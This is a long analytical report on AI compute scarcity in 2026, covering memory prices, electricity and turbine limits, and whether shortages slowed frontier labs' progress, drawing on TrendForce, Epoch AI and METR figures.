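If nothing else became cheaper or better, cloud companies would add 9 percent less compute in 2027 than in 2026. Their total compute would still grow, because new chips add to the old ones. By Epoch AI's count, new compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the drop would be abrupt. Even if everything besides memory improved by 49 percent per dollar, additions would grow by only 35 percent. With Deloitte's shares, additions would roughly double under the same assumption.

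The forecast is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own supply figures. TrendForce expects the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM, in bits, to grow 27 percent in 2027. If cloud companies received 27 percent more memory while buying 9 percent less of everything else, they would be fitting about 40 percent more memory to each unit of other equipment, just as memory became the most expensive part. Yet TrendForce expects pressure to use less memory. *AI存储税”！Trendforce称：2027年，存储将占主要云厂资本开支的68%* reports that, in TrendForce's view, cloud companies may cut the memory in each server, put less HBM in future AI chips or explore chips with a model's design built into the silicon. The forecast and the supply figures would be easier to reconcile if improved hardware gave more compute for the money not spent on memory, or if chip designers accepted lower profits. In either case, compute would grow faster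 than the spending figures suggest.

On 25 November TrendForce cut its 2027 memory market forecast to $1.15 trillion for DRAM, up 69 percent from 2026, and $419 billion for NAND, up 29 percent (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). Together that is about $565 billion more than in 2026. Deloitte expects hyperscaler capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. At that level, TrendForce's August shares would mean cloud companies pay about $550 billion more for memory in 2027, nearly the whole increase. All other buyers, including phone and PC makers, would together pay barely more than in 2026. That could happen if they bought much less, but it leaves little room for error in these estimates.

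A share closer to a third therefore seems more plausible than 68 percent, though even a third would be four times the 2024 share. Memory is making compute more expensive, but the evidence that it will reduce the amount of new compute in 2027 comes mostly from one forecast.

### Will prices fall?

Most forecasters expect DRAM prices to rise more slowly in 2027, and few expect them to fall. On 18 November TrendForce forecast increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Ordinary DRAM would then cost 8 to 31 percent more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects prices to settle around mid-2027.

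In Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), TrendForce gives two reasons why price increases are slowing. Long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy, and phone and PC makers can hardly absorb further increases. But even if server DRAM prices stayed at their end-of-2026 level, the 2027 average would be about 20 percent above the 2026 average, because prices were much lower in early 2026.

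These forecasts deserve some caution because they have changed quickly. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected DRAM revenue of $903 billion in 2027, and its "reduced" November forecast is still more than a quarter higher. On 6 November it expected price increases to accelerate in early 2027, but twelve days later it forecast smaller increases.

Prices could also fall faster than any of them allow for. TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply in 2026 was only 1 to 2 percent short of demand, though the gap would be larger if high prices had not already led phone and PC makers to buy less. Prices multiplied despite the small gap, partly because AI companies will pay very high prices for memory to avoid leaving expensive chips idle. A small surplus may push prices down just as sharply.

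NAND shows how quickly the balance of supply and demand can change. Prices for data-centre drives were on course to rise 235 percent in 2026. By November, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to slip by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall across all products from the second. Makers are expanding output by 25 to 30 percent, and Chinese cloud companies have cut their NAND orders because they have memory in stock and can't get enough AI chips to use it with. They also cut orders for server DRAM, which North American buyers quickly took up, but those buyers' extra NAND orders didn't make up for the Chinese cuts. DRAM prices have held up so far because a small group of very rich customers still wants more.

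It is hard to tell how much of that demand is real. DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) reports that by August, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their DRAM and HBM capacity for 2027, and that buyers mainly feared not getting enough. Under those conditions, a company that needs 100 units and expects to receive 70 percent of its order has good reason to order 143. Once suppliers can fill the whole order, it can cancel 43 units without using any less memory. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) warns of this kind of over-ordering and calls announced demand a poor guide to lasting investment. No figures show how common over-ordering is in 2026. *Micron’s memory boom* (Vellante, 2026) describes some new contracts that discourage it by making customers pay whether or not they take delivery. Such contracts protect suppliers only to the extent that customers can pay.

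New factories are the other threat to prices. MUFG expects meaningful new capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity. Creative Strategies' *Memory’s $200B Inflection* (2026) listed three usual signs of a peak: inventories at their lowest, the fastest year-on-year price growth and a turn in share prices. None had appeared by February. But on TrendForce's figures, price growth for server DRAM will have passed its fastest point by the first quarter of 2027, when prices will be about twice those of a year earlier, compared with about 3.7 times at the end of 2026.

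Suppliers expect the shortage to last longer, with tight supply into 2028 and beyond, according to TechRadar, which has also covered predictions that run to 2030. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) argued in February that this boom would be bigger than earlier ones and could outlast most expectations. Suppliers profit when customers fear years of shortage, because those customers will sign long contracts at high prices. But suppliers also know their own construction plans better than anyone else, and IDC, which sells no memory, has a similar forecast of relief in late 2028.

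Supply could get worse for some buyers in the near term. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow, so those sources may be describing the supply left for customers without long-term agreements.

DRAM prices will probably stay high through 2027, because the capacity is already sold and most new factories will open too late to change much. Whether they will stay high beyond 2028 is unclear. Predictions of a shortage until 2030 assume that AI spending will keep growing for four more years, but TrendForce says some cloud companies already have negative free cash flow (they are spending more than their business brings in).

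### A glut and a funding collapse would have opposite effects

Memory prices could fall because supply grows faster than demand, or because AI companies run out of money to buy memory. Shipments would rise in the first case but fall in the second.

A glut would help frontier developers because cheaper HBM and server memory would let them buy more compute with the same budget. The gain would be limited if logic wafers were still scarce, and chip designers might keep some of the saving as profit. Developers and cloud companies that had signed contracts at 2026 prices would benefit last, and could end up paying more than a rival that had waited.

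In a glut, memory makers would lose money and cancel new factories, as they did in 2023, so a new surge in demand would cause another shortage.

A funding collapse would make hardware cheap just when many developers could not afford it. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors to help pay for the compute they rent, whereas Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits. A developer short of cash would probably cut research before cutting the inference that brings in revenue, so its current products could hold up while its next models suffered. Its cloud suppliers would also be in trouble, especially those that had borrowed to build data centers.

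High memory prices could contribute to such a collapse. They raise the amount cloud companies must borrow or earn for each unit of compute, and TrendForce names their effect on investment plans as a key uncertainty for 2027. If cloud companies did cut back, memory makers would have less reason to finish the factories due in 2027 and 2028. Developers that survived would have cheap chips for a while, then several years of little new supply because companies had not invested in it.

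## Is electricity a tighter limit than chips?

Chips are a tighter limit than electricity for most of the largest AI companies in 2026, but electricity shortages are delaying many data centres. Electricity could become the main limit again from about 2028, when more chip factories open.

### How a data centre gets its power

Most data centres draw on the public grid. The developer applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load and what it would have to build first. In key American markets the wait for a connection is six years or longer, according to S&P Global, a financial data company. An industry source told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that a site with good land and fibre access still stalls if the utility can't commit to a connection date.

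The most efficient gas power plants need large turbines that only three companies make, and all three have long order books. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that GE Vernova has 116 gigawatts under contract and is now selling turbines for delivery in 2031. In one quarter, the company shipped 3 gigawatts and signed contracts for 20. Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 gigawatts and a wait of about three years, and Mitsubishi has a backlog of 32 to 35 gigawatts.

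Together that is about 220 gigawatts. All the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Many of the turbines will go to other customers, but Siemens Energy's chief executive said data-centre demand had led some of those customers to put off their decisions. AI demand has similarly pushed phone makers out of the memory market.

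A new power plant also needs step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of its output for long-distance lines. The average wait for a step-up transformer is more than three years, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*.

Local opposition can stop a project that has all of this equipment. In a Gallup poll cited by Business Report, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area. Fifteen state legislatures have considered temporary bans, and in July 2026 New York's governor enacted the first statewide moratorium, which gives regulators up to a year to write rules. After the midterm elections in November, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

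| | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gigawatt-scale data centre, from the start of construction | about 2 years |
| New chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
| Siemens Energy gas turbine | about 3 years |
| Step-up transformer | over 3 years |
| GE Vernova gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection in key US markets | 6 years or more |

Epoch AI's two-year figure makes data centres look quicker to build than chip factories because it counts only from the start of construction. By then a developer has usually arranged power, equipment and financing, which is why projects that break ground are more likely to be completed. Many data centres would take longer than a chip factory if the count began when the developer first asked a utility for power.

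### How many projects are late?

At least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval between January and mid-October 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (정, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects went ahead.

Data centre delays were common before 2026. The data firm Sightline Climate found that 26 percent of 110 projects due in 2025 ran late, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. Goldman Sachs found a similar rate over a longer period, when about 28 percent of data centres due within a year did not open on time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline warned in February that up to half of the projects due that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a typical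 build takes 12 to 18 months.

Longer-term plans are even less reliable. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Business Report counts about 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects still looking for power, compared with 183 gigawatts with signed agreements.

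Many of those proposals were never likely to go ahead. Developers often apply in several regions at once, so a company that applies in three places and builds in one abandons two thirds of its projects without losing any of the compute it wanted. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes an announcement as merely "a claim on power, land, equipment, cooling, interconnection, and political permission".

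Estimates of what is under construction also differ widely. In February, Sightline found only 5 gigawatts of the 2026 projects being built, mainly in the United States. SemiAnalysis expected about 20 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2026. The two firms may be counting different things. Sightline may leave out extensions to existing sites, for example. But the gap is too large to rely much on either figure alone.

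### What the companies say

Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. The next month Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the bottleneck was memory and had been power in the past. CNAS collected these statements and concluded that a company's tightest limit depends on the contracts and sites it already has.

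C. C. Wei of TSMC said in January that the bottleneck was his company's wafers. He had asked the cloud companies about power, and they told him they had started working on it five or six years earlier. TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, cooling systems and server racks, and Wei said all was well "so far", according to Stratechery.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A cloud company that wants more chips has good reason to tell its chipmaker that everything else is ready. Also, five or six years earlier, before ChatGPT, few companies could have planned for data centres of today's size.

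The companies' actions are more convincing. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity, and its customers were still raising their orders in October. Companies that expected to lack the electricity to run their chips would more likely have cut their orders. The rise in GPU rents can't settle the question, because the rent covers both the chip and its electricity, and a shortage of either would push it up.

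### Can data centres generate their own power?

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel makes the most detailed case that the United States can find enough electricity. He argues that developers don't have to wait for the three big turbine makers. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including converted aircraft engines, piston engines and fuel cells. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. Patel expects each of these technologies, and solar panels with batteries, to supply tens of gigawatts. He thinks on-site generators will power about half of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade.

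On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but Patel says this hardly matters. If electricity doubled in price, the cost of running an H100 would rise from about $1.40 an hour to $1.50. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1.6 to 2.5 kilowatts that a site needs for each H100 cost 8 to 12 cents an hour, so doubling the price would add about the same amount again.

Waiting for electricity can cost more than paying extra for it. A chip that would last five years loses a tenth of its useful life if it sits idle for six months. Spreading the same total cost over the remaining four and a half years would add as much as 16 cents an hour. On these figures, a company that already has its chips should be willing to pay double for electricity to avoid a six-month delay.

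Patel also thinks the existing grid has spare capacity, because utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand peaks. If batteries or standby plants covered those hours, he estimates that about 200 gigawatts could go to data centres, though he admits the regulation would be difficult. Data centres could also cut their own use during those hours. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system has reduced consumption by 25 percent during grid emergencies without interrupting critical work.

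Better chips also ease the power limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Those rates equal about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so each watt supports roughly 40 percent more computing every year.

Patel is less confident about labour, which he calls "a humongous constraint". A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would take more than 400,000 people. Patel expects developers to import large sections preassembled in Asian factories, which would reduce the work on site.

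The strongest opposing evidence comes from a July report by the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF), as covered by Latitude Media. BNEF counted 124 gigawatts of announced on-site gas power, but only a small share was under construction and most projects had not named an equipment supplier. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the only data centre running entirely off the grid, and it opened quickly partly because it used dozens of gas generators without permits. The Abilene site and Colossus 1, which also have gas plants, reported performance problems after they started up. Most new projects also come from first-time developers, who are more likely to run late.

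Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, also supports Patel's case because it shows that on-site power can work at that scale. He is probably right that enough equipment exists, but BNEF's count gives good reason to doubt whether hundreds of developers can install it on time.

BNEF also found that more than enough chip manufacturing was underway to meet demand. BNEF was forecasting to 2035, by which time chipmakers could build many more factories, while TSMC's Wei was talking about the next two years, so their claims don't necessarily conflict. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit the largest training runs before chips did, but by December 2025 its researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

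### How a power shortage can lead to a chip shortage

A company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, because it doesn't want to pay for hardware it can't switch on. CNAS points out that this gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Suppose a developer expects to have 1 gigawatt of power in 2028 and orders chips to match. If it later finds another half a gigawatt, it may be unable to get enough chips to use the extra power, because the chipmaker planned its factories around the smaller order.

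Utilities and turbine makers, in turn, risk losing money if the data centres they build for never get their chips. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual capacity from 20 to 30 gigawatts by 2030, but an analyst quoted by Jaffe said this would depend on firm orders. Like TSMC, the company doesn't want to be left with unused factories.

Rich companies can reduce the risk by securing more power than they expect to use. Patel's figures imply that 1 gigawatt of computing needs 1.3 to 1.4 gigawatts of gas turbines, because turbines don't run at full output and some power is lost on the way to the servers. At $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt, those turbines cost about $2 billion to $5 billion. Renting a gigawatt of compute costs $10 billion to $13 billion every year, so spare power is cheap by comparison. Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

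### Which limit affects whom, and when?

Chip production limits the total amount of new compute in 2026 and probably in 2027. A late power connection more often changes who gets that compute, because a cloud company can send the chips to another site. Power delays would reduce the total only if so many sites were late that there was nowhere left to put the chips.

Chips and memory are therefore the main shortage for Google and other companies that arranged their power years ago. OpenAI's executives have also named chips and memory as constraints, but power and permits have delayed some sites in Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. In September Oracle warned its partners that power could arrive late at a site in New Mexico, though it kept the planned opening date.

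Anthropic is exposed in a different way because it has turned to newer suppliers for some of its compute. It may be able to cancel its $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't finance its West Virginia data centre or misses the delivery deadline. Cancelling would protect Anthropic's money, but it would then need to find compute elsewhere. Smaller cloud companies without turbine orders or grid agreements are the most likely to be limited mainly by power.

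The tighter limit also depends on location. China is severely short of chips. American companies can avoid some power shortages at home by building in allied countries, but CNAS warns that restricting chip exports to those countries could make electricity the main limit again.

Power supply looks tightest from 2028 to 2030. Wei expects TSMC's capacity to start rising significantly in 2028, but a developer that joined a six-year grid queue in 2026 would not be connected until 2032, and a turbine ordered from GE Vernova would not arrive until 2031. Developers without earlier agreements would have to rely on smaller generators, batteries or spare grid capacity. If most of the on-site projects BNEF counted are still unbuilt by then, the extra chips could arrive before there is enough electricity to run them.

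## Has scarcity slowed frontier AI so far?

Scarcity has forced frontier developers to ration compute and pay more for it, but by the start of December 2026 it had not visibly slowed them. Their compute kept multiplying, and their best models kept improving at least as fast as before. It is harder to tell whether the models would have improved faster with more chips.

### Rationing in the spring of 2026

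The clearest signs of scarcity came in the spring, when Anthropic tightened limits on customers' use of Claude at busy times. It also scheduled training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, called buying compute "the lifeblood of our business". Anthropic held daily meetings to divide its compute between uses, according to *Anthropic is Winning*, a newsletter article based on podcast interviews.

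Other developers had similar trouble. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity", according to CNAS. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it could not get new servers fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year.

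This evidence shows that developers wanted more compute than they could get, but not that their progress slowed. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Few companies could have tripled their computing capacity in three months, even if chips had been plentiful.

Anthropic's limits didn't last long either. After agreeing in May to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the company stopped lowering Pro and Max subscribers' limits at peak hours and doubled some limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*.

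Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, but this is also weaker evidence of a slowdown in frontier AI than it seems. Three million could still be far more than Google made the year before. The shortfall also may not have affected Google DeepMind, the company's frontier lab. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so Google could have protected its own research by renting less to others.

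### What Anthropic's filing adds

In its October prospectus, Anthropic called the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warned investors that it might not get enough. Companies list a wide range of risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a shortage had already hurt Anthropic.

Anthropic spent $3.3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second. Josh You of Epoch AI found that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third. Its spending roughly tripled in two quarters, though the third-quarter figure may include some costs that the earlier ones don't. Even if the price of compute had risen 40 percent over that period, as the price of one-year H100 rentals did between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic would have bought more than twice as much compute in the third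 quarter as in the first.

Anthropic has also made large commitments to future spending. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The difference may come from newer deals that Forlini lists separately, which are up to $120.5 billion for compute from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding these to Forlini's count gives $788 billion to $813 billion. Some of the contracts start only between 2028 and 2031, so they did nothing to relieve the shortage in 2026.

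### Compute has kept multiplying

OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Epoch AI converts this power into a number of chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then dividing the added power by what each type of chip needs in a data centre. The result is consistent with OpenAI's reported spending of about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet grew steadily, it averaged roughly 1.06 million H100-equivalents that year, which implies a price of about $1.70 an hour for each. H100s rented for $1.45 to $1.95 an hour that October. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25 percent.

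OpenAI's growth in 2025 is good evidence that shortages of HBM and electricity did not stop it that year. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, when 3-nanometre wafers also ran short and memory prices soared. OpenAI has not published a power figure for the end of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by December. For OpenAI, that would be 2.6 to 3.2 times its power a year earlier, so its growth would have slowed slightly or not at all.

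The one sharp slowdown in the world figures came after 2023. The compute added each quarter grew about sixfold that year but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The packaging shortage may have contributed, but 2023 was an unusual year because ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips and the industry was starting from a small base.

Training runs would be a more direct test. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, the period when scarcity should have had the most effect.

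### Have models improved more slowly?

A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. In early 2025, leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. They almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes but completed fewer than a tenth of those that took over four hours.

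METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

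The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many more benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, choosing the values so that the gap between them best predicts the actual scores. This lets it compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, whereas models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. The best score shows no slowdown in 2026 that would suggest a chip shortage.

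Both measures depend heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up when reasoning models appeared, and those three mostly covered programming and mathematics. METR's newer tests of judgement gave worse results. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

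Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how fast models are becoming useful, but Naam's comparison gives no evidence that hardware is the cause, and a few months is a short time to judge a trend.

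### Anthropic sped up during the shortage

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

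Anthropic's speed-up is the strongest evidence against a slowdown because it came just as HBM makers sold out and TSMC's 3-nanometre lines filled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed about 80 percent of the current speed-up came from AI helping with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on scarcity, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

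A pseudonymous researcher doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Both companies may have gained from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, and Anthropic may have done so a year later than OpenAI. This would explain why the overall frontier kept advancing steadily even as Anthropic's progress accelerated.

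If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence that chips were plentiful, because a large one-off gain from a new training method could easily outweigh the harm from a shortage.

### What does Google DeepMind credit?

Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the company had found no significant speed-up in its research. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

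DeepMind found enough extra compute to beat its own trend in the year analysts cut their forecast for Google's chips, which is evidence that scarcity did not hold it back in absolute terms. But DeepMind's explanation makes it more plausible that scarcity held it back in a way the trend doesn't show, because if more compute produced a better model, an even larger supply might have produced a better one still.

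Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, later gave AI more of the credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may describe different periods, or AI may have suggested experiments that the extra compute then made possible. The October account deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements.

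### Other reasons for a slowdown

If progress does slow, hardware will not be the only possible cause. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees at both companies thought the strongest were too unsafe to release. A company that holds back a finished model will appear to have slowed, even though it had enough chips to build it.

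The measured trend depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Governments could also slow progress deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would probably reduce demand for research compute and push chip rents down, whereas a shortage pushes them up. Rents could therefore help to show whether a rule or a shortage had slowed progress, unless developers used the spare chips to serve more customers.

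Money was not Anthropic's main limit in 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

Slower sales aren't good evidence of a compute shortage either. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, a much slower pace than earlier in the year. Mowshowitz blames models that customers disliked, stronger competition from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. Anthropic's spending on compute rose by nearly 80 percent in the same quarter, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the main cause.

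### Would more chips have meant faster progress?

Progress can be fast and still be slower than it would have been with more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to estimate the difference. Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress depends on research labour L (human or AI) and research compute C:

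pace ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company has good reason to give them K times as much compute, because they have more ideas worth testing. The pace of progress then rises K-fold, with 55 percent of the credit (measured in logarithms) going to AI and 45 percent to compute. METR attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, and dividing that share in the same proportions gives AI 44 percent and compute 36 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this argument concerns the compute used for experiments.

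The same formula gives a rough idea of what a shortage might have cost. Suppose Anthropic had less research compute than it would have bought in a well-supplied market, but the same amount of research labour. If capability scores rise in step with software progress, its measured speed-up of 1.9 would have been larger without the shortage:

| Shortfall in research compute | Loss of pace | Speed-up without the shortfall |
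|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 12% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 27% | 2.6 times |

Every figure in the last column is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even if Anthropic had received only half the research compute it wanted, the loss would have been too small for METR's measurement to detect reliably.

Tadepalli's argument is weakest in assuming that each extra unit of compute costs about the same. If compute gets more expensive as a company buys more, the company will add less, and AI will deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled for METR's 80 percent to be right.

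A severe shortage could produce that kind of increase. If METR is right about AI's share, one possible reason is that Anthropic could not expand its research compute enough to keep up with its more productive researchers. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic did expand it, and scarcity did less harm. Anthropic's spending supports the second reading. Its total compute bill tripled in two quarters, and in the first half of the year more than two thirds of its compute costs went on something other than serving customers.

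Some evidence suggests that researchers still wanted more compute. Barlark quotes an Anthropic employee as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". But researchers can propose far more experiments when AI writes the code, so they may feel short of compute even while their supply is growing quickly.

Developers may also have sustained progress by shifting existing compute to reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a company's compute, the company can increase it tenfold with little effect on its other work. Once it takes half, it can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet, but the prediction covers another year.

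It may also be too early to see the effects of the 2026 shortage. The usual lags between making a logic die and releasing a model that benefits from it add up to 8 to 13 months. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines filled up in late 2025, so the first affected models would appear between the summer of 2026 and early 2027.

### What data would settle it?

The most useful figures would be each developer's monthly compute, divided into final training runs, experiments and inference. If scarcity were slowing research, growth in compute for training runs and experiments would slow before growth in capability did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular figures from all five developers would be far more informative, because one snapshot can't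 show a change.

Those figures would need comparable scores for internal models, dated by when developers finished training them. Otherwise, a model held back for safety could look like one delayed by a hardware shortage.

Records of chip orders may overstate how much compute developers wanted but could not get, because buyers may inflate their orders in a shortage. Records of how late each delivery was, and what the developer did in the meantime, would be more useful. If developers whose chips arrived late then fell behind rivals whose chips arrived on time, that would be strong evidence that the delays slowed them. But there are only five developers, and they also differ in their methods and staff, so it could take several years of deliveries to see a clear pattern.

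## Can computing power keep growing at this rate until 2030?

The leading developers' compute can probably keep growing three- or fourfold a year through 2027, but is unlikely to keep that pace until 2030. These companies have increased their compute faster than chip production has grown by using a rising share of the chips. Once they use most of them, their compute can grow only as fast as the world can make and pay for new chips, which may be about twofold a year by the end of the decade.

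### How fast is compute growing now?

Epoch AI tracks several growth rates that are easy to confuse:

| | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| New AI compute sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
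| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | since 2020 |

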